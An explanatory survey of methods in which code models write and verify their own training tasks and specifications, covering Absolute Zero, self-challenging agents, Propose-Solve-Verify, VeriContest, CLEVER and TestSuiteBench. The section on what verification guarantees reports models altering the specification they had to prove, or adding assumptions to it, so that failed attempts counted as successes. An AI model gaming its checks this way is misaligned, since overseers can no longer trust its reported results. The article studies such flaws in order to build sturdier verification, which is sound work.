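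Microsoft Research's article on the project, *AI self-play for algorithm design*, also notes that a solution may work only for the one input its puzzle checks. For example, a program could solve the subtraction puzzle by returning 124,653 without subtracting anything. Running the same checking function with many other values of x makes it harder for such a program to pass. Propose, Solve, Verify, a later method, goes further by having the model write formal specifications and requiring proofs.

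### Absolute Zero and its three kinds of task

The GPT-Neo models needed human-written puzzles to imitate. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed these too. Its system starts from one trivial program, which returns whatever it receives. A single model then proposes tasks and solves them, and reinforcement learning rewards it for both. CURE also trains one model in two roles, but people supply its problems and the tests used to check its programs.

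Each task in Absolute Zero comes from a program, an input and the output that Python gives when it runs the program on that input. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, so the input [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 6. The model can face three kinds of task:

| Task | The model receives | The model must give | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and [1, 2, 3, 4] | the output, 6 | compares the two outputs |
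| Abduction | the program and the output 6 | an input, such as [6] | runs the program on that input |
| Induction | some inputs and outputs, and a short message | a program | runs the new program on all the inputs |

In an abduction task, any input that produces the right output is correct, so [6] and [2, 4] are as correct as the original list. In an induction task, the model sees only half of the input-output pairs. Suppose it sees [1, 2, 3, 4] → 6 and [5] → 0, while [2, 2] → 4 and [8, 3] → 8 are hidden. A program that only stores the first two answers fails on the hidden pairs. The model also gets a message, which might be "adds up the even numbers". This helps because many programs fit a few examples.

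Python also screens each proposed task. The program must run without errors, avoid certain risky software packages and give the same output when Python runs it twice.

None of these checks tests whether the program is right, because the program defines the task. The leap-year function that tests only "year % 4 == 0" would make a valid deduction task, and the correct output for 1900 would be True. It could cause trouble in an induction task, because the method doesn't check the message and the proposer could write "finds leap years". If 1900 → True were among the hidden pairs, the method would reject a program that followed the calendar and accept one that copied the faulty rule.

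### Which tasks earn the proposer a reward

A proposer that earned points for every valid task could write nothing but easy ones, and one that earned points when the solver failed could write impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the solver attempt each task several times and calculate s, the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is

1 - s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

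As written, the formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver completes only once, although the researchers say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for four successes.

The two descriptions fit together because the solver makes a limited number of attempts. If its true chance of success is p, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 - p)^n, and the proposer then gets nothing. The expected reward is therefore (1 - p) - (1 - p)^n. This gives:

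| Solver's true chance of success | Expected reward, 8 attempts | Expected reward, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With eight attempts, the best task for the proposer is one that the solver gets right about 26% of the time, and with 64 attempts the figure falls to about 6%. More attempts give a better estimate of difficulty, but they also push the proposer towards tasks that the solver rarely solves. Some of those tasks may be hard only because the message is misleading.

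### How much the self-written tasks helped

Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. The average of the two final scores, 50.4%, was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-written problems. That model started from a different version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the comparison is not entirely even.

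Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time from a run with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The full method averaged 46.8%. Training on deduction tasks alone gave 43.3%, and removing the past tasks that the proposer normally reads before writing a new one gave 43.8%. Rewarding only the solver gave 45.4%, 1.4 points below the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising on varied, checked tasks, and less from training the proposer to aim at the right difficulty.

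*CompassPlay* (2026) supports this reading. It repeated the Absolute Zero setup with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and compared several ways of rewarding the proposer:

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None, only the solver earns rewards | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Similarity to useful practice | 58.4% | 50.4% |

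The difficulty reward added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics. The results without a proposer reward come from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

Two equally hard tasks can teach a solver very different things, which a measure of difficulty misses. *CompassPlay*'s own reward, in the last row, addresses this by calculating how training on a new task would change the solver's parameters. The reward is higher when the direction of that change is closer to the direction that would improve the solver on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. This works better on average, but it again requires a small set of human-written answers.

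In an experiment on theorem proving, the proposer saw a theorem and was rewarded for writing new ones whose proofs would train the solver in a similar direction. The easiest way to do this is to copy the theorem, and at one point 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Every near-copy had a verified proof, so checking correctness did not prevent the copying. *CompassPlay* reduced it by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording had changed.

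### Failure cases as counterexamples

A model can write puzzles without meaning anything in particular by them, but a task for an assistant starts with a request that the checker is supposed to capture. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, studied tasks of this kind. A model first explores a setting such as an online shop's customer database, using the same software tools that an assistant would have. It then writes a task with four parts:

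- an instruction in English
- a checking function, which inspects the result
- a working solution, which the function must accept
- three failure cases, which the function must reject

The last three are code, so a computer can run them. It resets the database before each check, and if anything fails, the model receives the error and can revise the task. The working solution guards against impossible tasks, and the failure cases are counterexamples that guard against a function that accepts wrong solutions.

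In one published task, a customer called Olivia Nguyen wants to return a skateboard from order #W112 and receive the refund through PayPal. The function looks up the order, then checks the number of the returned item and the refund account. Suppose that one failure case returns a helmet from the same order and another sends the refund to a credit card. Several versions of the checking function would then fare as follows:

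| What the function checks | Working solution | Helmet returned | Refund to credit card | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skateboard's number and the PayPal account | accepts | rejects | rejects | keep |
| An order that doesn't exist | rejects | rejects | rejects | discard |
| Only that the customer returned something | accepts | accepts | accepts | discard |

The working solution exposes the function that looks for a missing order, and the failure cases expose the one that accepts any return. Both faults occurred in practice. One generated task was to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, but its function checked only that the order's status had changed, so exchanging the wrong item would have passed.

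Failure cases catch only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Even the skateboard function, which Zhou and colleagues present as a good example, checks only the first item in the list of returns. If the order also contained a helmet, an assistant could return it along with the skateboard and still pass. A failure case with an extra item would reveal this.

Failure cases can't expose a mistake that runs through the whole task, as with the median specification whose example and counterexample shared its error. Suppose the model mistakes the helmet's item number for the skateboard's. It writes the instruction "return the skateboard", but the function requires the helmet's number, the working solution returns the helmet, and a failure case returns some other item. The solution passes and the failure case fails, so the task is kept. An assistant is then rewarded for making the same mistake and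 gets no reward for returning the skateboard.

The instruction is the only part of a task that isn't run as code, so a task can also be kept when its instruction leaves out necessary information. One such task asks to return a thermostat but doesn't say who the customer is or which order it came from. The working solution passes because its author already had the order number.

### What each part of the task contributed

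Zhou and colleagues measured how many tasks written by Llama 3.1 8B survived as they added parts. They also inspected 50 attempts at tasks from each version, all in the online shop:

| Parts of the task | Tasks that survived | What inspection found |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and checking function | 47.7% | many impossible tasks |
| The same, with a working solution | 9.5% | fewer impossible tasks, but more functions that accepted wrong results |
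| The same, with failure cases | 5.2% | no wrong results accepted, but many incomplete instructions |

Requiring a working solution increased the share of tasks whose functions accept almost anything. Suppose that 5 of 100 functions are this lenient and the other 95 are strict. The model's solutions pass all five lenient functions but, because the model often makes mistakes, only five of the strict ones. If only the tasks with a passing solution are kept, the lenient share rises from 5% to half. Also requiring failure cases that the function must reject reverses this, because a lenient function will usually accept them too.

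The inspection is small, and one of the researchers did the labelling. It found no wrongly accepted results in 50 attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own successful attempts at 800 generated tasks in each of four settings. They compared this with an earlier method, PAE, in which the model writes only instructions and then judges for itself whether an attempt succeeded:

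| Setting | Before training | PAE | Self-challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with tools | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Online shop | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline bookings | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, but more than half of the gain came from web browsing, where the checker only compares the assistant's answer with an expected one. The gains were much smaller in the shop and airline tasks, where the checkers inspect a database and failure cases can expose more errors.

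A second experiment indicates how much the checking matters. The researchers had the larger Llama 3.1 70B demonstrate the tasks and trained the small model on all of the larger model's attempts, successful or not, so the checkers' verdicts had no effect on training. The self-challenging tasks then led PAE's by only 2.1 points, 32.2% to 30.1%, compared with 10.6 points when the small model learned from its own successes. Better instructions probably also explain some of the larger gap, since a weak model copes less well with an ambiguous task.

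For the calculation setting, Zhou and colleagues also prepared 800 tasks from examples they had written by hand, then checked the tasks. Training on these worked better than training on the tasks the model wrote, so the model's tasks were still of lower quality even after filtering.

### Successors in 2026

Several newer methods change what a self-written task contains or how the model that writes it is rewarded. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes whole environments, such as word games, including the code that scores them. It also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward is the solver's success rate with the hint minus the rate without it. If the hint raises the success rate from 25% to 90%, the reward is 0.65. The model earns nothing for an environment that is impossible or that the solver always completes even without the hint, because the hint makes no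 difference.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight benchmarks than the best method that used a fixed set of environments. But the hint doesn't protect against shared errors. In the skateboard task with the confused item numbers, a hint that gave the helmet's number would turn failures into successes, so the faulty task could earn a high reward.

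In software repair, the model can start from existing code. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes Self-play SWE-RL, in which one model damages real software projects by removing code or undoing past changes and then learns to repair them.

*FACET* (2026) adds a failure case that the model doesn't need to invent. The checker must reject the starting state, before anyone has done anything. This catches tasks that can be passed by doing nothing, which is a common problem. Zhou and colleagues had to leave out 40% of the airline benchmark's own tasks because an assistant that took no action passed them.

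*VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated checkers, includes several correct solutions to each task, which the self-challenging format lacks. Suppose a customer wants to return a skateboard and a helmet, and the function requires the skateboard to come first in the list. The working solution lists the skateboard first and passes, and the failure cases fail as they should. Only another correct solution, with the helmet first, would show that the function is too strict. *VerifierBench* also tests checkers with partial solutions, near misses and attacks that fake the signs of success.

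Two methods come closer to catching the fault that failure cases miss. *AgentOmnia* (2026) adds a check that the request and the reference solution mean the same thing, which could catch the confusion between the skateboard and the helmet. *Veritas* (2026) has a model write the checker from only the task statement and the starting files, so the checker can't copy a mistake from a reference solution or an earlier attempt. A misreading of the request could still get past either method.

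## Formal specifications that restate the solution or accept too much

Running a checking function on a few inputs leaves every other input untested. A formal specification, written in logic, covers all allowed inputs, and software can check a proof that a program satisfies it. Even with such a proof, the specification may be too weak or only repeat what the program does.

### Three specifications for sorting

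A formal specification of a function usually has a precondition and a postcondition. Whenever the input meets the precondition, the output must meet the postcondition. Suppose the function must sort any list of numbers, so there is no precondition. For the input [3, 1, 2, 1], different postconditions accept different outputs:

| Postcondition | [1, 1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
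| The output is ascending | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The output is ascending and has the same elements with the same counts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The output equals sort(input), where "sort" is the program itself and is correct | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The same, but the program drops repeated numbers | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The postcondition "the output is ascending" is too weak. An empty list is always in order, so a program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies it. The postcondition also accepts the counterexample [1, 2, 3], although one of the 1s is missing. Requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, fixes this.

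The postcondition "the output equals sort(input)", where sort is the program being verified, states only that the program's output equals itself, which is true of every program. When the program is correct, the postcondition rejects [1, 2, 3], so it looks as strict as the repaired version. If the program drops repeated numbers, the postcondition changes with it, and the proof is as easy as before. Mutants of the program would not reveal the error, as with the leap-year test that recomputed the remainder, but someone who knows the right answer could notice it.

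Proving the repaired postcondition takes work. Insertion sort, for example, takes the entries one at a time and moves each back to its place among the earlier ones. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. In this case, the invariant is that the first k entries are in ascending order and the whole list has the same elements, with the same counts, as the input. This is true when k is 1, before any entry has moved. Each pass puts one more entry in place by swapping neighbours, which does not change the elements or their counts. When k reaches the length of the list, the invariant implies the postcondition.

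Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, and Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, can check such arguments mechanically. In Verus, the programmer or model supplies the invariants and other hints, and an automatic solver works out the remaining steps.

A bad precondition can also make a specification worthless. If the precondition requires the input to be sorted already, a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies even the repaired postcondition. If it requires a list with more than five entries and fewer than three, no input is allowed, so every program satisfies the specification.

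### Soundness and completeness

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it, and complete if every program that satisfies it is correct. For a sorting program, "the output is ascending" is sound but incomplete, so it misses some faults. "Each entry is larger than the one before" is unsound and raises false alarms, because correct programs fail it on lists with repeated numbers.

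"Sound" and "complete" have different meanings for a verifier, the tool that checks a program against a specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every program it accepts satisfies the specification, and complete if it accepts every program that does. Verus is sound if the tool has no faults, but it isn't complete, so it may reject a correct program whose proof lacks a hint. Even a sound verifier can accept a wrong program if the specification is incomplete.

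### When a specification may compute the answer

A specification can legitimately contain a way of computing the answer. For example, it could define sorting as "try every ordering of the input and return the first that is ascending". This is also a program, and a very slow one, since ten different numbers have 3,628,800 orderings. But it is short, a person can see that it is right, and it shares no steps with insertion sort. Proving that insertion sort always gives the same result would therefore be good evidence that insertion sort is correct. The proof would extend to all inputs the comparison that brute-force checkers in programming contests make on small ones.

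A specification that restates the solution is harmful because it comes from the program being checked, like unit tests copied from code. A useful test is whether someone could write and judge the specification without having seen the program.

### A model that trains on its own specifications

Wilf and colleagues used formal verification to train a model on problems that a model had written. The process starts with 274 specifications, which earlier researchers had translated into Verus from human-written problems, and then repeats these steps:

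1. The solver, a small model called Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, makes ten attempts at each specification. An attempt is a Rust program with the hints that Verus needs to prove it correct.
2. Verus checks the attempts. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the successful ones, using at most one per specification.
3. A proposer model reads 12 specifications with labels that reflect the solver's success rate: easy (80% or more), medium (20% to 80%), hard (below 20%) and impossible (0%). It then writes new specifications, a quarter of them for each label.
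4. Software removes duplicates and malformed specifications, and the rest join the pool.

The researchers train the solver only on successes because penalising it for every rejection would sometimes punish it for a correct program that lacked a hint.

The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded. AlphaVerus, an earlier method, prompts a model with 50 worked examples and does no training:

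| Benchmark | AlphaVerus | Trained on the starting specifications only | Trained on self-written ones too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 6.5% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| HumanEval | 7.2% | 11.0% | 16.2% |
| The 274 starting specifications | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |

The Verus versions of MBPP and HumanEval are the fairer tests, because the solver had trained on the specifications in the last row, though never on human-written solutions to them. More self-written problems also helped, and the score on the starting set reached 74.3% with 32,000 new specifications per round. Spreading 1,000 new specifications over five rounds raised the score to 42.3%, while using them all in one round raised it only to 21.0%.

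Wilf and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. These averages cover all three benchmarks and include results with five and ten attempts:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.3% |
| Without difficulty labels | 40.9% |
| With the same example specifications in every round | 38.7% |
| Without checking solutions before training | 27.9% |

Checking the solutions made by far the largest difference. Without it, the single-attempt scores were 11.3% on MBPP and 7.8% on HumanEval, so adding the self-written problems to the starting set barely improved the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other. The difficulty labels only loosely controlled how hard the problems were. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

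### What the training signal guarantees

Wilf and colleagues conclude that formal verification provides a "sound, non-exploitable training signal". This is justified for one important kind of cheating that unit tests allow, in which a solver earns credit for a program that works on a few test inputs but fails on others.

The guarantee also requires that the solver not change the specification. When Xie and colleagues asked models to add only a proof to a given program, changes to the program or its specification accounted for 36.0% of GPT-5.5's failures. Sosso, Arora and Spitters found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) that Kimi K2.5 sometimes added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, which turned some failed attempts into reported successes. Both groups used software to detect such changes. Xie and colleagues also disabled the Verus commands that accept a claim without proof.

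The larger gap is that the specifications themselves can be contradictory or too weak. The filter in *Propose, Solve, Verify* checks that a specification is well-formed, using a placeholder instead of a program. Wilf and colleagues write that this also confirms logical consistency, but Verus assumes the placeholder's postcondition without proving it, so a contradictory specification can pass. A specification for sorting that requires only ascending output would certainly pass. The solver could then write a program that always returns an empty list, Verus would correctly accept the proof, and the program would become training data for sorting.

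Nothing rewards the proposer for writing such specifications, which reduces the risk. But the solver would nearly always succeed on them, so they would receive the label "easy" and could become examples for the next round. The researchers don't report how many specifications were trivial. The solver still improved on MBPP and HumanEval, whose specifications derive from human-written problems, so the training taught it something useful.

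### VeriContest and outputs that a specification must reject

VeriContest tests specifications with examples of both right and wrong outputs. It contains 1,006 problems from the contest websites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a Rust program that the website accepted, a specification and a Verus proof. Experts wrote the solutions and specifications for 91 of the problems. A coding agent drafted the rest, and at least two experts reviewed each one.

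For each problem, Xie and colleagues prepared an average of 246 correct outputs, which the postcondition must accept, and 2,255 wrong ones, which it must reject. The correct outputs come from the accepted program. To get the wrong outputs, they had a model write five subtly faulty versions of the program, generated further mutants automatically, and altered correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.

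They also wrote a tool that turns postconditions into runnable code, which worked for 854 of the 1,006. Running this code on the wrong outputs revealed 60 incomplete postconditions. Experts examined the other 152 by hand and found 13 more. Across all stages of review, 132 specifications, about one in eight, needed correction.

One of the incomplete postconditions was for LeetCode problem 34, which asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 and -1 if the number is absent. The draft restricted positions that were zero or greater and defined when to return -1, but it didn't rule out other negative numbers, so it accepted [-9, -8]. In another problem, a program must work out how many burgers of two sizes use up given amounts of tomato and cheese, and return an empty list if this is impossible. The draft required the amounts to be feasible whenever the program returned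 two numbers, but it also accepted an empty list when they were feasible, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

The evidence for soundness is weaker. Xie and colleagues argue that a specification is sound if an accepted program provably satisfies it, but such a proof shows only that the specification allows at least one correct program. If a problem has several right answers, a specification that allows only the accepted program's answer would pass the same check.

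Ten models attempted the benchmark, with one attempt per task and no chance to run Verus. The table shows four of them, all from the first half of 2026:

| Model | Program from description | Specification from description | Proof for a given program | All three from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
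| Qwen 3.6 (27 billion parameters) | 82.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The specification scores partly measure familiarity with Verus. Syntax errors caused 72% of GPT-5.5's failures at this task. About 83% of its well-formed specifications were right, compared with about 42% of Claude Opus 4.7's, so misstated conditions were a bigger problem for Claude. The proof scores rise with feedback. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 14.5% of the programs correct after one round of repair with Verus's error messages and 48.5% after ten.

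A successful proof can mean little if the specification is weak. In its full solution to LeetCode problem 34, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program and Verus accepted the proof, but the only postcondition was that the output has two entries. A program that always returned [0, 0] would also satisfy it. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same problem, but its proof failed because it didn't connect the order of the list to the loop invariant. Keeping only verified solutions would preserve the nearly empty specification and discard the useful one. Self-set tasks include failure cases because requiring a working solution has the same effect there.

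### How CLEVER and VERINA prevent copying and trivial answers

Two earlier benchmarks use Lean. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, each with a specification written by people. A model must write its own specification from the problem description and prove it equivalent to the human one. It must also write a program and prove that it satisfies the human specification.

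Thakur and colleagues designed CLEVER partly in response to an older benchmark, FVAPPS, which requires proofs of only a few properties. In one FVAPPS problem, the program must find the lowest cost of persuading every voter in an election when some will follow others for free. The required properties are that the answer is never negative, never exceeds the total price of all the voters, and is zero when nobody needs persuading. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all three. CLEVER's specifications are meant to describe a program's complete behaviour.

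The specifications are also meant not to reveal the solution. One task is to decide whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most w. When the specification was the expression "palindrome and sum at most w", GPT-4o copied it as the program, and the proof was trivial. Thakur and colleagues replaced it with four implications, such as "if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false". GPT-4o then wrote its own palindrome check by comparing the list with its reverse, and its proof failed. Similarly, the specification for adding x and y requires the result minus x minus y to be zero, instead of giving the expression x + y.

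Copying from a specification like this isn't circular, because a person wrote the specification independently. If it is right, a program copied from it is right too. The copying spoils only the benchmark, because the model gets credit for a solution that was already in the specification. Some functions can only be specified by describing how to compute them. MD5, a standard method of calculating a checksum, is a particular sequence of steps, and Thakur and colleagues note that any specification of it must describe that computation.

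Programs copied from a specification can also be slow. When Xie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 both the description and the specification, 42 of its 1,006 programs ran out of time. The researchers suggest that models translate conditions such as "for all positions" directly into code instead of finding an efficient method.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, take a similar approach with 189 problems. They wrote the specifications so that models can't use them directly as programs, and they test each one with wrong outputs as well as right ones. In one problem, a function must remove the entry at position k from a list, counting from zero. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition has three parts, and each wrong output violates one of them. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]:

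| Condition | Wrong output that violates it |
|---|---|
| The output is one entry shorter than the input | [1, 2, 4] |
| Entries before position k stay the same | [2, 2, 4, 5] |
| Later entries move one place forward | [1, 2, 4, 4] |

If someone deleted one of these conditions, the test with the matching output would catch it. VERINA problems have a median of 12 negative tests each, some of which use forbidden inputs instead of wrong outputs.

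### What later results revealed about the benchmarks

In the original evaluations, no model completed more than one of CLEVER's 161 problems, and that one was the addition of two numbers. On VERINA, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the problems and adequate specifications for 52.3%, but found proofs for only 4.9%.

Coding agents that can run Lean and search its libraries have since done much better. In an early experiment, Sosso and colleagues gave agents VERINA's reference programs and specifications and asked only for proofs. Numina-Lean-Agent, which is built around Claude Code, proved 159 of the 183 problems that had no known errors. On the full CLEVER task, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems, GPT-5.4 completed 56 and Kimi K2.5 completed 35. These agents had one to four hours for each step, while the original study allowed ten minutes for all the steps together.

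Many of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications were wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 48 of them, the condition was mistranslated into Lean, most often as "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification for a function that finds the largest entry in a list might say "the list is not empty and the output is its largest entry". No output can satisfy this when the list is empty, so the specification rules out every program that must handle an empty list. Another 21 were based on a misreading of the description.

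Proofs alone exposed only about half of the faulty entries. Of the 81 entries with a flawed specification or supporting definition, Claude proved a program correct against 34 despite the flaw. These included 13 of the 17 entries where the flaw seemed to weaken the specification, since a weaker specification is easier to satisfy. Comparing the reference with a separately written specification revealed far more of the errors. An earlier attempt to find faults with automatically generated tests flagged only 18 entries.

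CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, even if they describe completely different tasks. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues propose comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

The researchers excluded four problems that nobody could complete as written and let each agent prove its program against its own specification. Claude succeeded on 96% of the remaining problems, GPT-5.4 on 90% and Kimi K2.5 on 75%. These figures count only specifications that the agents judged to be reasonable readings of the description. The researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but their inspection is weaker evidence than a proof.

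### Whether the specification matches the request

For 13 CLEVER problems, the human specification was sound, but no specification from Claude matched it, because the description allowed more than one reading. Many of the differences concerned edge cases that the description didn't settle, such as what to return when asked for the largest entry of an empty list. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 problems. It wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 matched the reference.

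A formal specification can also require more than the user needs. One problem in CLEVER is to compute the nth prime Fibonacci number. The formal version requires an answer for every n, but nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such primes, so nobody can prove that a program will always find the next one. Someone who wanted this program would probably be satisfied if it found the first ten.

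A proof can connect a program to a specification, or one specification to another, but it can't show that a specification matches the request, because the request is in ordinary language. Proving that a model's specification is equivalent to a human one shows that it is right only if the human one is. CLEVER's annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing one another's work, and half of the specifications were still wrong.

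Concrete outputs are easier for people to judge. Someone who wanted [3, 1, 2, 1] sorted would reject [1, 2, 3], but someone who wanted to know which numbers appear in the list would accept it. Each request has its own correct specification, and a model could prove a program correct for either one, regardless of which the person had in mind.

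## How well coding agents test software from a written specification

Most software never gets a formal specification, only a description in ordinary language. A coding agent that builds a program from such a description has to work out the tests from the same text. TestSuiteBench, which Egashira and colleagues released in October 2026, measures how well agents build and test whole applications this way, such as the database SQLite and the search tool ripgrep.

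### Building the specifications and the mutants

The benchmark contains 165 open-source command-line programs from an earlier benchmark, ProgramBench. For each program, a coding agent had already written a suite of reference tests, based on the project's own tests and on what the program did when the agent ran it. Egashira and colleagues removed tests that needed the internet, used too many resources or gave inconsistent results, leaving a median of 679 tests per program.

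The researchers inspected a few sets of developers' documentation, but these left out too much to serve as specifications. So they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write new specifications, with a median length of about 5,600 words, from the reference tests. Agents then tried to write programs and tests from each draft. When the draft, not the agent, caused a failure, another agent corrected the faulty passage. This continued until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among generated tests.

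Each mutant breaks one requirement in the specification:

1. Software picks up to six reference tests for each section of the specification.
2. For each of these tests, an agent changes the reference program so that it breaks the requirement and fails the test.
3. The researchers keep the three mutants per section that fail the fewest other tests, and an agent narrows their faults further.
4. They discard any mutant that passes its intended test or fails more than 20% of the others.

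Each program has 74 mutants on average. Narrowing the faults raised the share of mutants that fail exactly one reference test from 32% to 73%.

The researchers give the agent only the specification, no internet access, and a warning that mutation testing will follow. They then run its test suite on the reference program three times and count only the tests that pass every time.

### Valid tests that miss faults

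Six models wrote a test suite for each application and, as a separate task, a program. The table gives the mutation score, the validity rate and the share of reference tests that the model's own programs passed:

| Model | Mutants killed | Valid tests | Reference tests its programs passed | Cost of a test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
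| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

A test suite's validity rate is a poor predictor of how many faults it will find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same validity rate, but Astra's suites killed 12 percentage points more of the mutants. Gemini's suites killed about as many as Sol's, although more of Gemini's tests were invalid. More reasoning raised Sol's mutation score from 31.3% at its low setting, which cost $0.45 per application, to 46.5% at its highest, which cost $2.40.

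One of the mutants comes from ast-grep, a tool that searches code for patterns. Its "run" command accepts several paths, but the mutant ignores the second one, b.js. Three possible tests show what it takes to notice:

| Paths in the test | Reference program | Mutant | Test kills the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.js, which contains a match | finds the match | finds the match | no |
| a.js and b.js, with a match only in a.js | finds the match | finds the match | no |
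| a.js and b.js, with a match in each | finds both | finds only the match in a.js | yes |

Sol tested the command with one path, so the mutant survived. Opus tested it with two paths and checked both, which killed the mutant. A test with two paths can kill the mutant only if the second file affects the output.

Another ast-grep mutant survived both suites. It fails to find "await" expressions only in JavaScript, and only when the user gives no path and the tool searches the current folder. Opus tested "await" in Python and tested JavaScript with a different pattern, naming a file each time. A suite can cover every feature involved in a fault and still miss it if no test combines them.

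Some tests used the right input but checked the output too loosely. The same program can write a completion script, which helps a command-line shell finish what the user is typing. One mutant writes the script for the Zsh shell when the user requests the Elvish one. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

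### What limited the test suites

An agent unsure of the correct output might leave out a difficult test. To check this, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol a copy of the reference program that it could run but not read. This removed most of the oracle problem, because Sol could look up the output for any input. Its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. At least for this model, the difficulty was choosing what to test and what to check in the output.

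Sol also wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while Opus wrote only 9% fewer. Suite size can't fully explain why the agents missed mutants, though, because Opus still missed almost half of them.

Of the mutants, 73% are each detected by only one reference test, and the rest by at least two. By a rough calculation, a random half of the reference tests would therefore detect at least 57% of the mutants, slightly more than Opus did with nearly twice as many tests. A random fifth would detect between 24% and 42%, and Sol's score with a suite of that size falls within this range. Opus's extra tests found more faults, but many of those tests probably repeated checks it already had or covered behaviour that no mutant changed.

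Combining test suites from different models helped only a little. Opus's tests killed 54% of the 12,130 mutants, and adding Sol's and Gemini's raised this to 59%. If the three had missed mutants independently, only about 18% would have survived all of them, but 41% did. As with separately written programs that fail on the same inputs, the reason may be that some mutants are much harder to detect.

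Some agents wrote their own programs or mutants to try out their tests without being told to. Opus made mutants for 33 of the 165 applications, more than the other three models the researchers checked. This may have contributed to its higher score, but Sol made none and still did better than DeepSeek, which made them for four applications.

The quality of the specification made a much larger difference. For 30 applications with extensive documentation, Sol also wrote tests from the developers' own documentation. Compared with the results from the detailed specification, its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, its validity rate fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and it wrote 40% fewer tests.

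Part of the drop comes from how the comparison is set up. Each mutant breaks a requirement in the detailed specification, and an agent can't be expected to test a requirement that the documentation never mentions. Still, most real projects have documentation more like the developers' version, so the main results may overstate how well agents would do in ordinary use.

### Can agents verify what they build?

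Egashira and colleagues conclude that "agents can build software they cannot verify". They base this on the agents' programs passing about 92% of the reference tests while the agents' test suites kill about 55% of the mutants, but these percentages measure different things.

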